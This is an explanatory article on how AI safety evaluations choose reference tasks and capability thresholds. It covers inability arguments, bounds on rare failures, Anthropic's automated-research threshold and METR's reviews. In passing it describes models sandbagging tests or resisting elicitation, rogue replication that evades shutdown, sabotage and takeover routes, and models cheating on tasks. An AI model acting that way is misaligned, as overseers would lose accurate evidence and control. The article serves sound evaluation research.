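# Choosing reference tasks and capability levels for AI safety evaluations, and whether they cover rare, severe cases

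## What a reference task is and what it has to bound

An AI safety evaluation is a test that developers, governments or outside researchers run on an AI system to learn whether it could cause serious harm, or whether people can rely on it in a particular use. No evaluation covers everything the system will later encounter, so evaluators choose a reference task to represent the demands of real deployment and use the result to draw conclusions about tasks they have not tested. Sometimes they instead choose a capability level, which is a point on a scale of difficulty or skill that the system reaches at a stated success rate (the share of attempts that end in a completed task).

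The argument is usually part of a safety case, a format that several older industries already use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) define it as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if its developer deploys it in a specific setting. They say the developer has to show that the probability of catastrophe over the deployment period is below an agreed figure, such as 0.1%.

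### Why evaluators need a reference case

Evaluators often cannot safely or ethically run the task that matters most. For example, they cannot ask a model to help build a biological weapon and then wait to see whether the weapon works. Clymer and colleagues describe using a safe proxy task instead. For building a bioweapon, they suggest a set of questions on bioweapon development, with a pass mark of 50%. For surviving and earning money on the internet autonomously, they suggest opening an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, without human help.

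Researchers can try to measure how well such a proxy matches the real task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes placing tasks in a common space by similarity, and extending a finding to a distant, dangerous task only after the proxies have predicted results on nearby tasks. The paper's example of good enough prediction is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which would leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained.

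Even when the real task is harmless, it occurs far too often to test every instance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day.

Somebody also has to decide whether to release the system, and that decision needs a cutoff. In AI the cutoff is usually a capability threshold, the level at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes how companies write down these thresholds before they test. One example is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

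Other industries set limits on risk itself. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold isn't defined by such a figure, so whoever sets it must argue separately that the level is right. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rest mainly on inability arguments, which claim that a model is too weak to cause the harm, and expects most of the work to be in justifying the thresholds and the validity of the tests. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which works through a cyberattack example, likewise requires the developer to justify the choice of proxy tasks and the pass marks.

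Evaluators can set the reference case in several ways. They can look for a task that any dangerous system would have to pass, or take a percentile of the tasks that real users bring. They can read a level off the curve that relates a model's success rate to difficulty. They can also use statistical methods to forecast the worst failures from a small sample. A developer can start from an acceptable amount of harm and work back to a threshold.

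### The direction of the bound

Whatever the method, a result on the reference task has to bound results on other tasks, and the claim determines from which side.

The evidence that a model cannot do a certain kind of harm is its failure on a reference task. That failure carries over only to tasks at least as hard, so the reference task must be no harder than the easiest route to the harm. Similarly, a parent who wonders whether a toddler can get at the household's medicines learns little from watching the child struggle with a childproof cap if there are loose tablets in a handbag on the floor.

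A claim that people can trust a model with a job requires the opposite bound. Success on a reference task is evidence only about tasks that are no harder, so the reference task must be at least as hard as the hardest case the job will bring. A faultless hour on dry suburban roads tells a haulage firm little about whether a new driver can cross a mountain pass in January. A task of average difficulty, even one typical of real use, bounds neither claim, because the easiest attack may be easier than the task and the hardest part of the job may be harder.

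Clymer and colleagues build the downward bound into their definition of a proxy task. A system that can't do the task must also be unable to carry out any of the harmful strategies on the evaluators' list. If the red team, the people who play the attacker, leaves an easier strategy off that list, the proxy task is too hard, and a model could fail it and still carry out the easier strategy. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will miss some strategies, and ask for evidence that the team finds them about as well as real attackers would. They also recommend a margin of safety, which an evaluator can show by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and finding that it fails those too.

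A failure is also weaker evidence than a success for a reason unrelated to the choice of task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that completing a task proves a model has the ability, while failing may only mean that the testers did not bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, and can involve better prompts, tools, extra training on the task and a larger computing budget. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark. An inability argument based on that result would have been badly wrong, because with better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it had several.

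For a claim that a model can be trusted with a job, poor elicitation is the safer mistake because it makes the model look less able than it is. But trust depends on what a model will do as well as what it can do, and a model with the skill to handle every case in the job may still misbehave in some of them. Clymer and colleagues treat trustworthiness as a separate kind of argument for this reason.

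Both directions assume that a model that can do hard tasks can also do easier tasks of the same kind, but language models sometimes fail at the easier ones. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, a 2026 paper, defines a model's "zero-error horizon" as the largest problem size up to which it makes no errors, on the grounds that a high average score can hide careless mistakes on small problems. The horizon depends on how the prompt is worded. For the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five prompts, and the paper advises using the lowest value where safety is at stake.

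### Three distributions with tails

The tail of a distribution is its rare, extreme end. An evaluation has to deal with at least three distributions. An AI agent that handles refunds for an online shop can illustrate them.

Most refund requests are routine, but a few are hard, such as one involving a bankrupt courier, two currencies and an expired gift card. A system's deployment distribution is the range of inputs it receives in real use and how often each occurs. Whether the shop can let the agent handle refunds unsupervised depends on the hard end of this distribution. If the concern is fraud, the easy end matters instead, because a thief will use the simplest trick that works.

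Even when difficulty is fixed, the agent's behaviour varies between inputs. It also varies between repeated samples of the same input, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a fixed query produces a given unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They found that this probability was small but above zero for many queries, including some attempts at misuse that the model refused nearly every time. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives one in a million as an example. At that rate, an evaluator who draws ten answers per prompt will almost never see the behaviour. Tests can also miss failures that only rare inputs trigger. Clymer and colleagues compare these to a weak brake cable that holds through every test but snaps in some car once enough have been sold.

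The severity of a single event also matters. Most mistaken refunds cost the shop the price of a shirt, but a mistake repeated across the whole customer database could cost it the year's profit. Safety engineers combine the severity of harm with its likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds because they use a model's capabilities as a proxy for both, and often neglect outside factors such as who is likely to attack.

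A reference case can cover one of these distributions and miss the others. Suppose the shop gives the agent its fifty hardest refunds, once each, and the agent gets them all right. The shop has learned a good deal about how the agent handles difficult requests, but almost nothing about whether it makes a one-in-a-million mistake on an ordinary one. If the shop instead ran an ordinary request a million times, it would learn about rare mistakes on that request but almost nothing about difficult requests. Neither test measures how much harm a mistake would do.

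### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, and the uses are independent, so that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. A single use goes well with probability 1 − p, and n uses in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in 10,000, a test of 100 uses has about a 1% chance of showing at least one failure. The chance is 63% over 10,000 uses and exceeds 99.99% over 100,000. When p varies between queries, Jones and colleagues calculate this chance as one minus the product of every query's (1 − p). A few risky queries often account for much of the total.

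The same formula applies to attackers who can try repeatedly. A model that completes a harmful step in 1% of tries will probably look incapable in a single run, but an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. A low success rate therefore supports an inability argument only if the attacker has few tries or cannot tell which ones worked.

The expected number of failures is the number of uses multiplied by p. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this to show that models with similar benchmark scores can differ by an order of magnitude in expected failures at deployment scale. The count depends on what the evaluator calls a failure, and the paper calculates it for harmful answers alone and for broader definitions that add other non-refusals and gibberish.

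Evaluators seldom know p and often know only that n trials produced no failures. They can still calculate how large p could be without making that result surprising. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound, or "rule of three", which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Zero failures in 1,000 tests gives a bound of 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, because 0.3% is the highest rate that the test did not rule out.

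Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, applies the bound to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. A model that answers none of them harmfully could still have a failure rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of getting through all 520 without failing. Bringing that chance below 5% takes about 2,995 prompts, or about 300,000 for a model that fails once in 100,000. Checking aviation's one-in-a-billion limit in the same way would take about three billion flight-hours without a failure.

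These figures assume independent trials, but test prompts are often variants of a few templates. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a group of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation of results within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. Sampling several answers per prompt complicates the count further. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, for which the company reported four flagged prompts out of 328. Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were bad. A reader can therefore bound the share of prompts that cause trouble, at 0.33% to 3.09%, but cannot calculate what share of the answers users receive would be bad.

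The rule of three describes passive sampling, and a targeted test can be more informative. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One such campaign that finds nothing provides about as much evidence as 4,400 prompts without a failure would provide for telling a failure rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate. To estimate the 90% figure, Kaur proposes running the same campaign against a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never publish the result.

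The last condition, that the test inputs come from the same distribution as real use, must hold however many trials are run. In Kaur's extreme case, all the harm comes from inputs that the test almost never samples but users send constantly, so a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. If the online shop tested its agent only on refund requests in English, 3/n bounds the failure rate only for those requests.

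## Tasks a model must pass before it could cause serious harm

One way to set the reference case is to find a task a model must be able to do before it could cause the harm. If every route to the harm requires that task, and the model cannot do it, a single test covers all the routes. Evaluators do not have to know what users will type or how often. They also do not have to catch a one-in-a-million misbehaviour, because it cannot lead to serious harm if the model cannot do the task.

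The argument also holds if the developer loses control of the model. Clymer and colleagues require an inability argument to hold in any realistic setting, even one in which the developer has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and removed every restriction. They compare the model to a potential diamond thief who is an infant and cannot walk yet. The diamond's owner doesn't need to jail the infant or trust it to be honest. They rate this kind of argument as able to give strong confidence, and as practical because a company can run the tests without new research.

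### The argument step by step

If any model that can cause the harm can also take the necessary step, and any model that can take that step can also pass the proxy task, then a model that fails the proxy task cannot cause the harm. The disputes are about whether each of these two assumptions is true for a particular harm and test.

Evaluators first list the routes by which a model could cause serious harm. Clymer and colleagues allow either a proxy task for a step common to all the routes or a separate proxy task for each route. In one of their routes, an AI system breaks into a developer's servers over the network and copies the weights of a more powerful system. The proxy task is to find weaknesses in how a server checks logins, given a list of the relevant information. A proxy task should be easier than the step it represents, and this one is, because a real intruder would have to gather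 that information first.

For cyberattacks, Goemans and colleagues give a more detailed list in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Each route to harm consists of an attacker, a method and a target. The developer must test at least the routes that need the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that doesn't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous on harder ones. In their example, a person with some technical background but no security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a cybersecurity apprentice.

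This saves a lot of testing, but the developer has to know which routes are easiest. Governments keep some attack methods secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities. They do not try to list attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the inability argument in their template covers only known kinds of attack. For the rest, they rely on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. A developer that has published the weights cannot take the model offline, and any developer has a commercial reason to hesitate. Clymer and colleagues propose a further check on the list, in which independent experts write a "risk case" against the developer's safety case and the regulator weighs both.

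The developer then builds the proxy task. The cyber template uses capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the player must find a hidden string of characters in a target system. One set of challenges tests whether the model can discover vulnerabilities, and the other tests whether it can exploit them. The developer must justify the tasks and the pass mark separately.

The tasks are adequate if a model that fails them could not cause serious harm by the route they test. A developer can argue that the tasks resemble steps an attacker would have to take, or that scores on them strongly predict success at those steps. The second kind of evidence is weaker than the argument requires, because scores may predict real ability well across many models but still be misleading for one model that is poor at the tasks and good at the real steps.

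The pass mark is adequate if models that score above it would help a real attacker and models that score below it would not. To set it, evaluators need to know how the non-expert and the apprentice perform on the same challenges with only internet search. Suppose, for illustration, that non-experts solve 10% of the challenges and apprentices solve 40%. If the pass mark were 60%, a model could fall below it and be judged safe even though it brings a novice up to apprentice level, however realistic the challenges were. Goemans and colleagues prefer to measure these baselines experimentally, but warn that volunteers in a study may not have a criminal's motivation. They also point out that a developer in a hurry to release has an incentive to choose tasks on which its model does badly.

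Once the tasks are set, evaluators try as hard as they can to get the model to pass them. Clymer and colleagues recommend supervised fine-tuning, in which evaluators train the model on demonstrations of people doing the task. If the model still fails, it probably had no hidden ability to do the task. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good attempts, is weaker evidence because this method can only strengthen behaviour that the model happens to produce.

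Even fine-tuning on demonstrations can fail to reveal an ability. The demonstrations may be too few or too similar, the training may go wrong, or the model may be able to do the task by a method the demonstrators did not use. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training or deliberately underperform in tests (sandbagging).

Goemans and colleagues accept limited effort to draw out a model's abilities if the attacker is a novice, but for a sophisticated attacker they want evaluators to keep improving prompts, tools and training until the model no longer fails for spurious reasons and further work brings little improvement. A state might still do better, for instance by training the model on a private database of software flaws, so they recommend a lower, more cautious threshold.

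Developers have fallen short of much simpler standards. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, acknowledged in the October 2024 entry of its public safety policy history that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model reason in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, which keeps the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low.

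The last step is to add a margin for later improvement. A test measures what the model can do at the time, but users keep building better software around it (scaffolding), and anyone who has the weights can train it further. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but Clymer and colleagues think it is difficult to rule out that future scaffolding could make even a model like that dangerous, so they ask for a large margin.

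Requiring a safety buffer is easier than measuring one. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer large enough that a model that passed its tests would stay below the threshold through sixfold further scaling. In 2024, the company reported that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish such a buffer. It said that its techniques could not predict one with confidence and that it had used rough predictions and past observation instead.

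Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as weak in one respect, how far they extend to more capable systems. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the listed dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money online to support itself. The choice of proxy task affects how soon the argument stops working. An easy proxy gives strong assurance while the model fails it, but models will pass it long before they are dangerous, and passing it is not evidence either way. A hard proxy stays useful for longer but is more likely to be harder than the real route to harm.

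### When a model fails every time

If a model fails every attempt at a task, evaluators cannot measure its success rate directly. By the rule of three, a model with no successes in 100 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 3%. Ruling out much lower rates takes far more attempts, which is impractical when each one lasts hours. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed several ways to estimate success rates too low to observe.

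One of their methods splits the task into milestones that the model has to reach in order. Evaluators start the model from each milestone in turn, with the earlier work already done, and measure how often it reaches the next. They then multiply:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ given M₁) × … × P(Mₖ given all earlier milestones)

Suppose a task has two milestones and the model has a 1-in-20 chance of passing each. It then completes the whole task one time in 400, and 100 full attempts have a 78% chance of producing no successes. Only about five of those attempts would reach the second milestone. If the evaluators instead make 100 attempts at each milestone separately, they use roughly the same computing power, and the variance of their estimate of the whole-task success rate is 9.5 times lower.

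Researchers later tested the method on ten small tasks that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o could sometimes complete, so they could compare the estimates with real success rates. When they counted only the runs that passed every milestone in order, the real rate fell inside the estimated range on nine of the ten tasks. But the real rate was above the estimated range on seven tasks when they counted every run with a correct final answer, which is what people care about in practice. In one task, a chain of puzzles hidden in folders, the milestone estimate was 39%, but the model succeeded 79% of the time.

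The estimates were too low because most tasks have more than one solution, and the milestones describe only one. A model may take the steps in another order, skip a step by guessing, or do the work without showing it. In one problem, the researchers expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. Missing a solution within a task is the same mistake a red team makes when it leaves a route off its list. This is dangerous for an inability argument because it makes the model seem less capable than it is. The error is small only for tasks with one obvious path, such as downloading wallet software, creating a Bitcoin wallet and generating an address.

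If the model cannot pass even one milestone, Phuong and colleagues measure how much help it needs. At each step, the model produces several possible continuations, ranked by how likely it was to write them. An expert goes down the list and picks the first that makes progress. Picking the continuation in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so the first position counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the third as about 3.6. Each extra bit halves the estimated chance of success.

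Even a trivial step counts as at least one bit, so adding ten steps that the model always gets right, such as printing a greeting, lowers the estimated chance of success by a factor of about 1,000 while the real chance hardly changes. Two tasks with the same number of bits can therefore have very different success rates, and no formula can convert the number of bits into a success rate.

The same ten-task comparison supported this. The simplest task was to submit the number 1 and keep doubling it. The model succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert-help method estimated its chance of success at 0.4%. The method gave a higher estimate, 0.8%, for a programming task that the model completed in 1% of full attempts. The researchers tried a replacement in which the expert counts how many of the continuations make progress, and its estimates followed the real success rates more closely. However,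 it assumes that a continuation the expert rejects could never have recovered. The researchers concluded that evaluators should not base critical decisions on any of these methods except full attempts at the task.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has published several versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, since 2023. The part on automated research addresses the concern that AI systems able to do AI research could speed up progress so much that every other danger arrives sooner. This part began as a bounding task but now differs greatly from one.

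The early measure tested general autonomy with five tasks, each of which would take an expert two to eight hours. The threshold was an aggregate success rate of 50%, and a task counted as solved if the model managed it at least once in ten attempts. That rule makes the threshold easier to reach than it sounds. A model that solves each task in only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of solving it at least once in ten, so on average it would pass about half the tasks. A warning threshold that is too easy to reach is safer than one that is too hard. By October 2024 Anthropic had replaced these placeholder tasks with others that it considered a better measure of the same two-to-eight-hour standard.

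Under the second version of the policy, which took effect that month, a model would instead cross the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", meaning growth in the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In March 2025 Anthropic split the two conditions into separate levels. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could do the entry-level job. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could bring about as much growth in effective computing power in one year as occurred in two years at the average pace of early 2018 to early 2024.

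A company could not simply assign a model a researcher's job as it would a coding problem, so it still needed tests to show that the model could not do the job. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports that the model had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", as quoted in the newsletter *The Memo* (2026). Those evaluations therefore no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out that the model had reached the threshold.

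In one of these tests, the model had to speed up a kernel, a piece of low-level code that runs on a chip. SmarterX, an AI education company, reports that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up, exceeding the 300-fold threshold, which represented 40 hours of human work.

After such a result, the inability argument no longer holds, though the result does not show that Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job, since speeding up a kernel is only one part of that job. Anthropic still concluded that the model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it liked. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

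The third version of the policy, from February 2026, replaced the reference task with an outcome. The current wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July and gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate and that automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

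In the April update, version 3.1, Anthropic had already clarified that the doubling referred to the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. Some readers had taken the earlier wording to mean the productivity of researchers. The two can differ widely, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the results. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power over a year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, they would make two such years of progress in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

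Models cannot saturate an outcome as they can a test suite. An outcome also measures what people are worried about directly, so nobody has to argue that a proxy is adequate. But it gives less warning. A model fails a bounding task before the danger exists, whereas Anthropic could observe a doubling of progress only after the acceleration had started. The policy allows the company to act on an expected doubling, but that expectation needs evidence, and the tests that might have supplied it are no longer informative.

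It is also difficult to attribute faster progress to automation, because a company may have hired more people or bought more chips. The policy requires Anthropic to separate these causes. The doubling must also be measured against the fastest extended progress that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, over at least three generations of models. As AI does more of the work, that comparison period will be further in the past.

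Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 found that AI had made AI research at the company significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to a summary by the brokerage Webull. Anthropic rated the risk as low and said its models did not meet the threshold, but it was less confident in the estimate than before because its most concrete task-based tests were saturating.

### METR's review of the February 2026 risk report

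With the tests saturated, Anthropic relied largely on an internal survey of 16 members of staff. The most detailed outside examination of the survey is *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's report claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of the company's entry-level researchers, and the survey was the main evidence for this.

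The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. METR considered this a significant flaw in evidence for a "very low" risk, and recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

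Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of another or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR found no sign of strong pressure, although it saw only summaries of these conversations. It still thought the procedure could bias the result, because Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. Staff also learned from the survey's title and introduction that it was meant to help rule the threshold in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

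One of the five participants never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) listed this as a significant issue in the original version of its review, because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Better wording would not have made the survey much more informative. METR already doubted, based on its own experiments on software developers, that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

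Two of METR's objections are about the choice of reference task, and even a perfect survey would not have answered them. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in every dangerous field, because it said it understood AI research best. METR thought it likely that AI research would be automated early, but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields.

The more serious objection is that the harm may not require full automation. Progress might still accelerate enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction of research. A model could then cause the harm despite failing the reference task. The policy's separate condition on the pace of progress covers this case, but the survey about entry-level researchers did not test that condition.

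METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion even so. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. The months of public use are reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but that evidence did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR also limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, which excludes the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

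The review was not fully independent, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says it wants future agreements to drop the veto.

### Allowing for the next model

METR's evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later model for programming, started from a level of ability far above either model's. Risks from automated research can arise inside a company before it releases anything, so METR asked what OpenAI might build over the following months and whether that could be dangerous.

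Two abilities would have changed METR's conclusion. One was speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold compared with no AI help, or otherwise setting off a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability. The other was "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources to run without human support and evades attempts to shut it down. If a model can do neither, METR thinks the overall risk of an AI takeover is probably low, though it accepts there may be other routes, such as sabotage within an AI company.

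To speed up engineers' work tenfold, a model must be reliable enough to work with almost no supervision. If people must still spend a fraction r of the original working time on a task, the speed-up on that task cannot exceed 1/r. METR estimates that, at least in some areas, reading, correcting and understanding AI-written code takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it, so engineers who have to do this cannot achieve a tenfold speed-up. METR also expects rogue replication to require great reliability, because the system would have to keep working while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it.

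METR then compared these requirements with its measure of a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost six hours. METR simulated many plausible growth rates from OpenAI's past models and projected them over the next six months. It started the projection from before the release date in case OpenAI already had a similar model in internal use. METR took the 97.5th percentile of the results, which was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026.

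METR expected most other reasonable ways of doing the calculation to give results below 20 hours, and judged even 20 hours too low for either danger. A model at that level would still fail about half the time on jobs such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. METR had reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5, finding that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create either danger unless progress departed from the trend.

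This form of the safety margin is more demanding because METR had to state how fast the margin might shrink. The gap between 2 hours 42 minutes and 20 hours also leaves room for some measurement error. The estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes when METR left out seven faulty tasks, and was 3 hours 50 minutes when METR counted successes the model had obtained by cheating.

The tests had not been shown to measure time horizons as long as 20 hours. To estimate the longest horizon its tasks could measure, METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any model had achieved on each task. This was about 10 hours, or just over 15.5 without the faulty tasks, and METR called both figures significantly biased upward. The judgement that 20 hours is still safe therefore rested on experience with weaker models, which had usually done worse in messy real work than in tests.

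The forecast also depended on information that METR could not check. OpenAI stated that its training had not suppressed the relevant abilities, that it knew of no evidence contradicting the results, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR (2025) reported that OpenAI's answers to a similar checklist for GPT-5 had made it more confident in that evaluation. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR assumed OpenAI's statements were true and made its conclusion conditional on there being no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power.

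## Setting the reference level by a percentile of real tasks

METR's forecast started from a dangerous level of ability and assessed how close a model was to it. Many organisations instead need to know whether a model can do the work they are about to give it. To find out, evaluators can describe the distribution of tasks that users bring, choose a percentile of difficulty and test the model at that level. A task at the 99th percentile is harder than 99% of the tasks in real use.

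The advantage of this method is that it bases the level on evidence about use. The online shop's records might show that most of the trouble comes from orders that arrived in three separate parcels, even though managers had assumed that refunds in foreign currencies were the hardest. The shop can also explain the result easily, by telling its insurers what share of past requests was no harder than the ones in the test.

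This approach suits the claim that people can trust a model with a job. It does little to support an argument that a model is unable to cause harm, because an attacker, such as a thief seeking a fraudulent refund, does not choose a method at random from past cases.

### From usage records to a test

Evaluators first take a random sample of real use, and they have to decide what counts as one item. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions by an AI agent, such as running code or sending a message. Anthropic warns that sampling tool calls over-represents work that takes many of them. A programming job with 200 calls counts 200 times as much as a restaurant booking with one, so the 99th percentile of tool calls may be a very different level from the 99th percentile of jobs.

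The evaluators then score each sampled job for difficulty, rank the jobs and pick a percentile. The choice should depend on how many jobs the model will do. Jones and colleagues, who study the probability of bad behaviour rather than difficulty, match the 99th percentile to 100 queries and the 99.99th to 10,000. By the same reasoning, the hardest of 10,000 jobs will usually be around the 99.99th percentile of difficulty.

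Suppose a model will do a million jobs. A reference level at the 99th percentile leaves 10,000 jobs harder than any the result covers. The model could pass every test and still fail half of those jobs, which would be 5,000 failures. A reference level at the 99.99th percentile leaves only 100 harder jobs, but evaluators need a much larger sample to find that level. A sample of 1,000 jobs will contain about ten above the 99th percentile, about one above the 99.9th, and probably none above the 99.99th.

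Finally, the evaluators collect tasks close to the chosen level and run the model on them. They must also decide how often the model has to succeed on these tasks, which depends on how success varies with difficulty. Models sometimes fail at tasks easier than ones they can do, so a careful evaluator would also test some ordinary tasks.

### Scoring difficulty

The simplest way to score a task is by the time a skilled person would need to complete it, which is the scale METR uses for time horizons. Almost any kind of task can be placed on this scale, so a percentile is easy to define. But a task can take a long time without being hard to think through.

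Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is right. It is harder to pass than a single addition because there are more chances to make a mistake, but it needs no more mathematical ability. They therefore treat working time as a scale of its own, called "volume", which is one of 18. It rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need.

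Eleven of the other scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five cover fields of knowledge, and one covers how unusual the task is. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+, and a rubric describes each level and gives three example tasks for it. A classic puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

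Rating thousands of tasks by hand would be slow, so Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, apply the rubrics. They compared its ratings with levels that five people had agreed on after discussion. The rank correlation averaged 0.86 and was at least 0.75 on every scale. *Scales++* (2025), a follow-up meant to make testing cheaper, uses GPT-4o's ratings on sixteen of the same scales to choose small subsets of benchmarks.

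Zhou and colleagues rate models on the same scales as tasks. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, calculated from tasks whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B, an open model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the test's 699 hardest questions 500 times would have lowered that percentage to below 40% but left the ability at 4.3. This is useful for a percentile test because a benchmark's mix of tasks rarely matches what users bring.

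Separate scales can also show a weakness that isn't visible in a single score. In one of their illustrations, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model's total is higher than the task's, but the model will probably fail because the task requires a 4 on the second scale and the model has only a 2.

With 18 scales, tasks no longer fall in a single order, so "the 99th percentile" is ambiguous. An evaluator could take the 99th percentile on each scale separately. In the worst case, a different 1% of tasks would exceed the limit on each scale, leaving 18% of all tasks outside the reference case. If the demands were independent, about 17% would be outside it. To be sure of leaving out no more than 1% of tasks in total, the evaluator would need to use roughly the 99.94th percentile on every scale.

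The scales are also least informative at the top, where a high percentile is likely to fall. All tasks at level 5 or above are rated "5+", so if 3% of a company's jobs have that rating, the 99th percentile has no definite level. Among 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues found very few that were extremely difficult for the best of their 15 models. Newer models have overtaken the strongest of these, OpenAI's o1, so such questions are probably even scarcer now.

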